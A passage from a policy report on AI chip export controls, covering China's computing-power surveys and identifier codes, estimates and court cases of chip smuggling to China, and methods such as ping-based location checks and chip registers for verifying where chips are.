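Energy rules provide another set of records. A company generally needs to pass an energy review before it builds anything that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, enough to run about 570 H100s and their cooling. Officials therefore learn about a large data centre before any chips arrive. Inspectors may also visit later. For example, Shanghai's 2026 energy inspection plan includes computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, or 2 megawatts.

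Electricity use is a poor way to count chips, however. China's computing facilities used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about 1.6% of the national total, according to 中国电子报 (2026). That could run about 19 million H100s all year, nearly nine times the number in the conversion above. Much of the electricity must go to ordinary servers, storage and less efficient chips.

### An identifier for computing resources

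The 2025 action plan would give every computing resource a code describing its owner, industry, location, type and specification. This is the part of the system that looks most like a chip register, but a resource can be a virtual machine or a software interface through which customers use a service, as well as a physical machine.

CAICT says in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告(2025年)* (2026) that the codes can point to a city, a data-centre zone, a server or even a single chip. They do this by combining network addresses, software identifiers and hardware addresses. MIIT's construction plan for the nodes (2026) sets out how a provider gets a code:

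1. The provider registers with a node's service centre, which verifies it.
2. The identifier system assigns the resource a unique code.
3. The provider files the resource with the national node, and the region adds the code to its own database.
4. The nodes collect data on how customers use the resource and pass it to the national node.

Companies build the trading services. The provincial communications administrations, which supervise telecoms for MIIT, run the regional identifier and monitoring systems, so the companies selling computing time do not keep the official records.

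The monitoring in the last step could reveal more than a list of chips and addresses, which would not have identified Tencent as Datasection's reported customer in Osaka. The Chinese nodes are supposed to collect information from resource providers, trading platforms and application providers. If that information includes customers' names, officials could see who is using a cluster as well as who owns it, at least when no intermediary is involved.

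By December 2025 the national platform had 1.02 million identifiers from 136 providers, covering 117 EFLOPS, according to CAICT. That averages about 115 trillion calculations per second per identifier, less than an eighth of an H100's speed, so most of the identifiers can't represent modern AI chips. Some probably represent ordinary servers or virtual machines. The same hardware may also appear twice, because the 1.02 million includes separate identifiers for total capacity and available capacity.

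Coverage was still low. The 136 organisations were about 2% of the more than 7,000 that provide computing power in China. Even if all 117 EFLOPS were 16-bit AI computing, they would have been less than 15% of the previous June's national total.

### Do private companies have to take part?

Private companies have little choice about answering the surveys. Under Shanghai's notice, each company was responsible for its answers and could not normally change them later. Shanghai also promised a way to trace bad data and hold companies accountable. MIIT has further leverage over companies that rent out data-centre space or cloud services, because they need a telecommunications licence.

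Joining the interconnected network looks more voluntary. Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration (2026) invited computing suppliers to apply to become partners on the city's platforms. Applicants had to promise to connect their resources, report their type and scale, and provide a stable service. In return, they could find customers through the platforms.

A company that needs all its chips for its own AI models has no computing power to sell, so it gains little from joining the identifier system. It also might not have to join, since the plan covers only public computing power. Some of the largest clusters in China could therefore stay outside the system even if MIIT meets its 2028 target. The surveys and automated monitoring are more likely to cover them.

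| System | What it records | Must companies take part? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 national survey | Computing power, number of chips, share made in China | Yes, for the operators it covers | Position on 31 March 2025 |
| China Computing Platform | Computing centres and their resources | Yes, above 100 racks in the 2024 survey | Automated monitoring of all provinces due by end of 2026 |
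| Identifier system | Resources that providers connect to the network | Apparently not | 136 providers in December 2025 |

### Could China turn this into a chip register?

Of the five jurisdictions, China has probably gone furthest towards a national count. It has asked operators how many chips they have, is automating its monitoring, and has designed a code that can identify a single chip. Officials could also compare their H200 import approvals with the next survey to check whether the chips are where they expected.

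Counting computing power is easier than keeping a register of individual chips, though. The new codes describe a resource and where to find it on the network. If a company moved a GPU from Guizhou to Shanghai, the GPU's location and network address would change, and the published plans do not describe how officials would recognise it as the same one. Adding the manufacturer's serial number to the code would solve this. To keep a register, MIIT would also have to make owners report sales, repairs and disposals, and extend the system to chips that companies keep for their own use.

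Smuggled chips are harder to count because their owners have good reasons not to declare them. Declaring them could attract the attention of customs, or show that a state-funded data centre had ignored the bar on foreign AI chips. Owners might also worry that a leak would lead to American sanctions. The simplest way to avoid these risks is to leave smuggled chips out of survey answers about the number of chips and the share made in China.

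Comparing the declared chips with a site's electricity use would expose only some of these omissions, and a cluster of 200 H100s might fit in a site too small for the 100-rack list. Other operators have an incentive to overstate what they have installed, such as a local government that wants to show that its new computing centre is a success.

If owners had hidden 200,000 smuggled H100s from the surveys, the official total would be too low by about 200 EFLOPS, or 9%. Planners deciding where to build data centres could tolerate an error of that size, but anyone using the register to trace smuggled chips would not find the hidden ones in it. China could offer an amnesty to owners who declared smuggled chips, but it does not seem to have announced one.

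## Where have these regimes lost track of chips?

Nobody knows how many AI chips have reached China in breach of American export controls. The central estimates for 2024 and 2025 run from about 380,000 to 470,000, but the real number could be less than half that or more than double. Court cases cover only some of these chips, but they are the best evidence of which records and checks failed.

### How researchers estimate smuggling

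Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first detailed estimate of smuggling in 2024 (CNAS 2025). They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each seemed to sell in a year. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. For example, two sellers could have been advertising the same chips.

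The research group Epoch AI made two calculations in *Diversion and resale* (2026). For the first, it added up chips that had allegedly gone missing outside China, according to indictments and news investigations. It reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected cases. The second calculation followed CNAS in looking at sellers inside China. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 *H100 equivalents* respectively, and Epoch combined them into an estimate of about 660,000. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B200 counts as more than two.

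The table shows the medians and 90% ranges from Epoch's comparison of the main estimates. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk, with CNAS for 2024 | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
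| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for the two years without naming its source. The source is probably Epoch's estimate of 466,000 chips, since ChinaTalk's closer figure of 452,000 counts H100 equivalents rather than chips.

If Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 H100s is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In the 16-bit calculations China uses for its official statistics, that many H100s provide about 650 EFLOPS, equal to 30% of the total China reported for June 2026. That total may leave out many of the smuggled chips.

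### Why the known cases don't reveal the total

Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that the more than ten smuggling schemes uncovered so far set a minimum for the total amount of smuggling. To estimate the total, researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. For example, if investigators had found 100,000 diverted chips, the total would be 200,000 if they had caught half of them, but a million if they had caught a tenth.

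Epoch's central guess is that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of chip smuggling. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to it. Epoch says there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the true share is closer to 10% or 80%.

Even the minimum is uncertain. The cases on Epoch's list add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, but Epoch calls this total "neither a ceiling nor a floor". Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Super Micro prosecution and the unexplained gap in the records of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, account for about 90% of the total. Counting only cases that ended in a conviction or a guilty plea would give a much lower figure. One such case, involving the company Hao Global, adds only 1,776 H100s.

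Many smuggling deals probably never come to court. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress that The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks in mid-2024, and that each network provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Epoch thinks the true total is almost certainly higher than the sum of the public allegations.

### The Taiwanese servers

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged nine people over exports of Super Micro servers containing Nvidia B300 chips. Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Customs officers stopped another 56. B300 servers normally hold eight GPUs, so the 74 servers would have contained about 590 GPUs,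 a tiny fraction of any estimate above.

The buyer, the Taiwanese company Flying Tiger Technology, ordered 130 servers through a distributor. Nvidia and Super Micro had rules that should have prevented diversion. Buyers had to be on an approved list and could not resell the servers, and any order for eight or more required a site visit, according to *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026).

On 8 September 2025, Flying Tiger's president declared that the company was the end user and would install the servers in Taiwan. Two days later, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro inspected the data centre where Flying Tiger was supposedly renting space. The space clearly had too little rack room, electricity and network capacity for 130 servers, according to *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查* (葉, 2026). Prosecutors say that some of the visitors knew this and kept quiet, while others knew nothing of the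 scheme. A senior manager at Nvidia's Taiwan unit then allegedly emailed superiors that the check was complete and asked them to approve the order.

The companies therefore had a declaration, a named site and an inspection, but the people responsible for the inspection were allegedly part of the scheme. An official with no stake in the sale could have found the problem by asking the electricity supplier whether the site had enough power for the servers. A B300 server can draw about 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them would need nearly 2 megawatts.

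Government checks worked only at the end, when customs officers noticed irregularities in the last shipment, which was bound for Japan (Taipei Times, 2026). Luck also played a part, since the investigation grew out of a drugs case, according to 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*.

Japan may have missed an opportunity too. Its control list has covered AI servers this powerful since May 2025, so anyone who imported the eight servers and re-exported them to Hong Kong should have needed a licence from METI. It isn't clear whether anyone applied for one, or whether the servers were only in transit through Japan.

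The prosecutors charged eight of the defendants with breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth in a related case about money allegedly taken from the distributor. They put the illegal profit at about US$21.2 million. They want the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager, whom they accuse of trying to shift the blame. They asked the court to be lenient with two defendants who confessed.

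Nvidia said it would help the Taiwanese authorities resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrests of two former employees. When prosecutors filed the charges, the man they describe as being in charge of Flying Tiger was still wanted, according to Focus Taiwan. In September, 三立新聞網 reported that investigators were looking for more accomplices and examining the Chinese buyers. The court does not seem to have reached a verdict by early December.

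### The Super Micro prosecution in the United States

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert Super Micro servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; a general manager in its Taiwan office; and an outside broker. The alleged scheme was much larger than the Taiwanese one. An unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

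The company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, a figure that news reports often give as the value of the smuggled servers. The Justice Department's most specific claim is that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors also say that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there. Epoch therefore assumes in its model that the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Servers worth the higher amount would contain about 80,000 chips.

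An ordinary sale to a company in Southeast Asia did not need an American licence at the time, so Super Micro relied on the buyer's documents about the end user. Prosecutors say the defendants and executives at the buyer falsified them. Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer's storage sites in August 2025, and the US Commerce Department carried out its own inspection. The defendants allegedly prepared for both by setting out non-working replicas in place of the real servers, which had already left for China.

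An inspector who only counts machines and reads their labels can't tell a convincing replica from a real server. Turning on a random sample would have revealed the difference, though the inspector would have needed electricity and technical help at the warehouse. The government had some warning of the scheme. Epoch notes that BIS put shipments to the buyer on hold long before the charges became public.

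The most serious charge, conspiring to violate export-control law, carries up to 20 years in prison. Conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States carry up to five years each. Liaw left Super Micro's board after he was charged (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The broker was arrested the same day as Liaw, but the Taiwan manager was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

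### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

Since 2020, American rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found silicon made by TSMC. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The United States added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

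Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These were *dies*, the bare pieces of silicon that manufacturers build into finished processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis says Huawei depended on this stock to keep up its Ascend production through 2024 and 2025.

Huawei's newer Ascend 910C processor contains two dies, so 2 million dies would be enough for a million processors. At about 800 trillion 16-bit calculations per second each, these would provide 800 EFLOPS, compared with 650 EFLOPS in Epoch's median estimate for smuggled Nvidia chips, which excludes the Huawei dies. Huawei's real total is probably lower, because some dies would have been faulty and it also needed enough high-bandwidth memory to go with them. Even so, one failure at a foundry may have given China about as much computing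 power as all the smuggled Nvidia chips.

TSMC knew how many of these chips it had made, which company had ordered them and that the company was Chinese, but it apparently didn't know that they were for Huawei. Taiwan's government had no special reason to examine the order, since it did not add Huawei to its own entity list until June 2025.

This case has led to regulatory changes rather than a public criminal trial. In January 2025, BIS introduced the rule that makes foundries presume certain advanced chips are for AI data centres unless they can show otherwise. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

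### How Nvidia's position has changed

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that he pointed to the weight of one of the company's large AI systems, nearly two tonnes. This was a weak argument, because smugglers can send heavy equipment by ordinary freight. In the weeks around his statement, the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China.

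In fiscal 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia said this was because many customers handled their invoices centrally in Singapore. The difference shows that an invoice address is a poor guide to where a chip went, but it is not evidence of smuggling.

Huang gave a different answer to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

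The written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), was more careful. Nvidia's chief executive said he believed the company had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. This leaves open whether Nvidia unknowingly sold chips to smugglers. Huang also said that no company could stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia had created two senior posts, a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence.

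The statement also presents Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's voluntary monitoring service, as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but an operator with smuggled chips would have a strong reason not to install it.

Senators asked Huang about Megaspeed, in particular. By November 2025, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch. Epoch assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 went to China. Huang told the committee, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and promised to keep investigating, but an independent count of the chips would be better evidence than his belief. Senators also questioned him about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's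 Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Huang denied giving the executive confidential information.

The day after the hearing, Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that it was re-evaluating some shipments of export-controlled products in Taiwan to check that they complied with American rules. Stan reports that the company also delayed its quarterly report and that its board was investigating whether anyone had broken export controls. The filing suggests that Nvidia was no longer sure its earlier checks had been good enough, but it is not an admission that the shipments were illegal.

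### Which measures might have caught them?

The table gives a judgement on whether each measure would have exposed the diversion or, for Megaspeed, explained the missing chips. Each judgement assumes that the measure was in force at the time and that officials, not the seller's staff, were responsible for it.

| Case | Export licence | Check on the buyer | Chip register | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
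| Taiwanese servers | Possibly | Probably | Probably, if customs used it | Probably |
| Super Micro servers | Possibly | Probably | Unlikely on its own | Probably |
| TSMC chips for Huawei | Unlikely on its own | Possibly | Unlikely | No |
| Megaspeed | Possibly | Possibly | Probably | Probably |

The buyers in both server cases allegedly lied to the manufacturer about the end user, and they could have told a licensing officer the same thing. A licence requirement would at least have involved someone outside the company. It would also have made it harder to send the 16 servers that went directly from Taiwan to China, because the exporter would have had to hide their destination. Taiwan's planned prison terms would add a stronger deterrent. The American licence requirement of November 2026 would now cover the sales to the Southeast Asian buyer if that buyer was in one of the listed countries.

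A register would have been most useful in the Taiwanese case. Flying Tiger would have had to register 130 servers at an address in Taiwan. If customs officers had compared the serial numbers of outgoing servers with the register, they would have found machines leaving the country that were supposed to be in a data centre. A register would have helped less in the Super Micro case, because the buyer could have reported that its servers were still in the warehouse, and the replicas would have seemed to confirm it.

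A location check, which times a chip's reply to a signal from a server, could have exposed both schemes if someone had investigated the chips that failed to reply. A replica can't send a valid reply, and a working chip in China can't reply as quickly as one close to the server. The check wouldn't have exposed Huawei's scheme, because TSMC's customer was a Chinese company and finding the chips in China wouldn't have been suspicious. To catch that diversion, TSMC or an official would have had to work out whose design the factory was making.

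## How can the location of a chip be checked after delivery?

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the main methods and found this one the most cost-effective.

### Five kinds of check

Feldgoise told Tavenner that a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. This means, roughly, that an outsider can confirm the result, the result is close to the truth, the chip's holder would find it hard to fake, and officials can run the check again.

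The study covers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory tools, and geolocation. The table splits geolocation in two and adds Avellar's effectiveness ratings for some of these methods.

| Method | What happens | Meets all four CSET criteria? | Avellar's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes | High |
| Mail-in inspection | The holder sends in chips that an official picks | No | High |
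| Video inspection | An official watches through cameras | No | Medium |
| Inventory tools | Software reports which chips an operator has | No | Not rated |
| Geolocation by GPS or network data | Satellite signals or network connections indicate a position | No | Not rated |
| Geolocation by ping | A trusted server times the chip's reply | Yes | High |

None of the methods that failed were secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. GPS, for example, can give a position to within a few metres, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) points out that the public signals are unencrypted and easy to fake. Researchers once used false signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. GPS reception is also unreliable inside data centres.

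Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen then simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, they estimated the cost of physical inspections and of ping-based verification, and how many diverted chips each method would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification. One likely reason is that an inspector has to travel to every site, while a single server can check thousands of chips.

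Ping-based verification may not catch most smuggling. Feldgoise said it has "serious limitations that reduce its usefulness" and recommended supplementing it with physical inspections, especially to follow up leads. For now, the CSET researchers want BIS to let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

### Visits, parcels and video calls

An inspector needs to know which chips should be at a site. BIS has quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings, but these show what exporters shipped, not what is at the site now. BIS already requires inventory records and twice-yearly reports from data centres in one of its programmes for approved foreign buyers, and Avellar suggests requiring the inventory records more widely.

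At the site, inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and make sure that the machines work. The best test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key. Inspectors should also check who is showing them around. One of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

Inspectors who visit only the data centres that companies have declared could miss AI chips held elsewhere, even if they inspect carefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a similar problem in the 1980s, when its heavy reliance on routine inspections of particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

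In Avellar's version of a mail-in inspection, BIS would choose chips at random by serial number and give the holder perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Staff would check the chips and send them back. Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chips were already in the country.

This should be manageable for data centres, which replace faulty GPUs anyway. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, technicians replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs a year. BIS could also lend the holder a spare.

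Avellar and CSET disagree about how well mail-in inspections would work. CSET's concern about security seems reasonable, since a flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes only about five or six hours. A smuggler might be able to bring back one chip in time, but probably not a large random sample. Embassy staff would also have to recognise replicas and swapped labels, which might be difficult even for customs officers, who have more experience of smuggling.

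Video inspections are cheaper than in-person ones but easier to stage. The IAEA watches nuclear material with fixed cameras in containers that show signs of tampering. For AI chips, an official could instead ask an employee to carry a camera through the data centre. Avellar warns that AI could generate a convincing live video of a site, so the official should make unpredictable requests, such as to see a particular rack or have someone hold up a code.

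### How ping-based verification works

A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to measure how long the reply takes. Location checks that use pings require each chip to have its own secret key. The verifier, which could be a government or the manufacturer, also needs a trusted *landmark server* in a known place.

1. The server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
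2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip and that nobody prepared it in advance.
4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.
5. The server converts this time into a maximum distance.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms), or a thousandth of a second. The signal has to go there and back, so:

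**Maximum distance (km) = 300 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2**

If the reply arrives within 1 ms, the chip is at most 150 km from the server. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run in a straight line, and network equipment adds delays. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

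A chip's holder can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, as long as its key is still secret, but a slow reply proves very little. According to IAPS, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

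### From Frankfurt to Kinmen

The method works best when chips are far from places where they are not allowed. The table shows how quickly a chip would have to reply to a server in one city to prove that it was not in another. The distances are approximate.

| Server | City to rule out | Distance | Reply must arrive in less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Beijing | 7,800 km | 52 ms |
| Osaka | Shanghai | 1,360 km | 9.1 ms |
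| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 4.0 ms |
| Taipei | Fuzhou | 250 km | 1.7 ms |
| Gdańsk | Kaliningrad (Russia) | 100 km | 0.7 ms |
| Kinmen | Xiamen | 25 km | 0.17 ms |

A chip in Frankfurt with an ordinary internet connection should easily be able to show that it isn't in Beijing. It is harder for a chip in Taiwan to show that it isn't in China, because the two are so close. If a chip replies to a server in Taipei within 1 ms, it is within 150 km of the server, so it can't be in Fuzhou or on Pingtan, a Chinese island about 180 km from Taipei.

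But a chip in Taichung, about 130 km from Taipei, would need at least 1.3 ms to reply over ordinary fibre. A chip that replied in that time could be nearly 200 km from Taipei, so officials could no longer rule out Pingtan. They would need another server in or near Taichung.

The method is unreliable on Kinmen, an island that Taiwan governs just off the Chinese coast. Every extra 0.1 ms of delay adds 15 km to the maximum distance, so small delays in the network or the chip could make it impossible to rule out that the chip is in Xiamen, on the mainland. Someone would then have to check in person.

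Hong Kong has the same problem because it borders the mainland city of Shenzhen. Chinese companies reportedly have to keep H200s in Hong Kong, but a timed reply could not show that the chips were still there.

### Tokyo or Shanghai?

IAPS's 2024 report was an early analysis based on typical internet delays, not tests on AI chips. IAPS imagined a Japanese company buying a controlled chip and either installing it in Tokyo or reselling it to a restricted Chinese company, which installed it in Shanghai. In both cases, the nearest landmark server was in Osaka.

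IAPS used the speed of signals in fibre, about 200 km per ms, and measured the delay in one direction:

- **Tokyo:** 4.665 ms × 200 = 933 km
- **Shanghai:** 24.24 ms × 200 = 4,848 km

IAPS concluded that the first chip was unlikely to be in China. The second could be in either country, so officials would have reason to investigate.

The result depends on which signal speed officials assume. A signal could travel faster than 200 km per ms over a sufficiently fast connection, but never faster than 300 km per ms. If officials use the stricter figure of 300 km per ms, the chip in Tokyo could be up to 1,400 km from Osaka. That is just far enough to include Shanghai, so an honest owner would fail the check. IAPS thought a strict limit might cause such failures in more than half of cases.

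A server in Tokyo would solve the problem for this owner. IAPS originally thought that several dozen servers would probably be enough worldwide, but later estimates were higher. The servers would also have to be in the right places and secure against tampering.

### What has Nvidia built?

Since IAPS's analysis, researchers have tried a basic version of the method on H100s, and Nvidia has developed its own location verification software. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have better security features than older ones.

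An Nvidia official said the location estimate would be comparable to what other internet-based services provide. That might be good enough for an operator tracking its own chips, but it is less reassuring for a government that the operator might be trying to deceive.

Nvidia launched the software as Fleet Intelligence and at first let operators choose whether to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require *neoclouds* outside the United States to use the service. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia says the service lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

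Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* also reported that cloud providers there would have to join Nvidia's monitoring programme to become official partners. An operator that refused to install the software could therefore lose business.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. That is less than a quarter of Epoch's central estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The new requirement should increase coverage, but it would not apply to manufacturers, banks or other companies that buy GPUs for their own use.

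Some sellers welcome the software if it leads to faster approvals. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with operations in Malaysia, as saying his company would use it if that helped customers get GPUs. He was more worried about the new American licence rules, which add work even for customers that have already passed background checks.

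### Chips that do not reply

A chip can't reply to a ping until it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. Avellar points out that the method therefore provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers may find it easiest to divert them. Officials could set a deadline for every delivered chip's first reply. If a whole shipment missed the deadline, they would know where to start investigating.

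Some legitimate data centres will never reply to location checks, because their operators keep sensitive systems off the internet. These sites would need inspections or another arrangement. If officials exempted them, smugglers would have a reason to claim that their own sites were sensitive too.

Other chips will stop replying because they break. At the replacement rate in Illinois, an operator with 100,000 GPUs would lose about 450 a year. Investigating every one would waste a lot of officials' time, but an operator that reported 5,000 failures would stand out. Officials could also ask to see the broken chips, or proof that the operator had returned or destroyed them.

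### Recognising a chip without its key

Ping-based verification fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key. Another computer could then answer in the chip's place, and the chip could be anywhere.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each GPU by its hardware. Even chips of the same model behave slightly differently, and these differences can serve as a fingerprint. In small-scale tests, the method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

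This is promising, but a perfect score in a small test doesn't show that the method would work for millions of chips. Suppose it wrongly matched two different GPUs once in every 10,000 comparisons. A test on 30 GPUs involves only 435 pairs, so it would probably show no errors. But comparing one unknown GPU with a million records would produce about 100 false matches.

False matches would matter less if an official only wanted to confirm a GPU's claimed identity. But the manufacturer or the government would still need to record each fingerprint in advance, and researchers would need to show that fingerprints stay the same as chips age. A fingerprint test might also take much longer than a ping, so engineers would have to find a way to combine it with precise timing.

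### Feasibility, privacy and trust

Hoefer argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated facilities, and making sense of their locations would take vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. The objection about infrastructure is weaker than it was in 2025, now that Nvidia monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Location checks can also be useful without being continuous. Hoefer's point about cooperation is stronger, because when a chip in another country fails a check, somebody has to get permission to investigate.

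Experts also disagree about how long the checks would take to introduce. In 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated ping-based tracking highly feasible but gave a timescale of two to four years. Avellar includes it among methods that governments or companies could introduce in about a year. The shorter estimate looks plausible for recent Nvidia chips, but older models and other manufacturers' chips may take longer.

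The strength of the privacy objection depends on how precise the checks are. A reply within 1 ms places a chip in a circle of about 70,000 square kilometres, nearly twice the area of Taiwan. The circle is too large to identify a building, and the ping doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. IAPS says the method would let owners make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are, and would not allow invasive monitoring without their involvement.

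More servers would make the checks more precise. In research with many well-placed servers, the typical error fell below 10 km. Taiwan would need an especially dense network because it is close to China, but it has strong military reasons not to let outsiders locate its data centres. A government could reduce the risk of revealing those locations by having the servers record only whether a chip passed the check, not its estimated position.

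Some critics fear that location checks would lead to kill switches, though a ping can't disable a chip by itself. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the American bill prohibits kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody should read the bill as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, or another law could require one, so the bill's wording is unlikely to reassure China.

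When Nvidia announced the service, it said that the program on customers' machines could not change how the GPUs were set up and would be open source, so customers could inspect it. This should help an operator check what data leaves its site, but not what Nvidia or the US government does with the data afterwards.

Governments might also hesitate to rely on Nvidia, which makes money from the customers it would be checking. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors accuse an Nvidia manager of helping a buyer pass an inspection. Japan or Taiwan could instead run its own landmark servers and keep the results. The government would still need Nvidia to enable the function on the chips and provide a way to check their signatures, but it would not have to rely on Nvidia to report where the chips were.

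## What would a national register of AI chips require?

Timing a signal can show roughly where a chip is. Officials also need a record of who holds the chip and at which site to know whether it should be there, so IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central chip register. Companies already have most of the information a register would contain. Governments lack an initial count of installed chips, and usually have no law requiring owners to report what happens to the chips afterwards.

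### Proposals since 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme for checking how companies train AI models, not for catching smugglers. Each chip would occasionally save a trace of the model it was training. Developers would keep records that let inspectors match each trace to a training run. Governments would keep a directory of who owned each chip, from the factory onward, so that nobody could train a model on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

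Saving and matching the traces would need new firmware and solutions to open research problems. The directory needs neither, and most later proposals are versions of it. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed a US register of exported chips with random inspections. In 2025, CNAS drafted a simpler rule that would require owners to notify BIS of large transfers. *OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an international non-profit that would run a register. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies track the most advanced chips from fabrication to destruction.

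*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the most demanding version of a chip register. This draft treaty would ban AI far more capable than people and put nearly all AI chips in monitored sites.

| Proposal | Main aim | What owners would not have to report |
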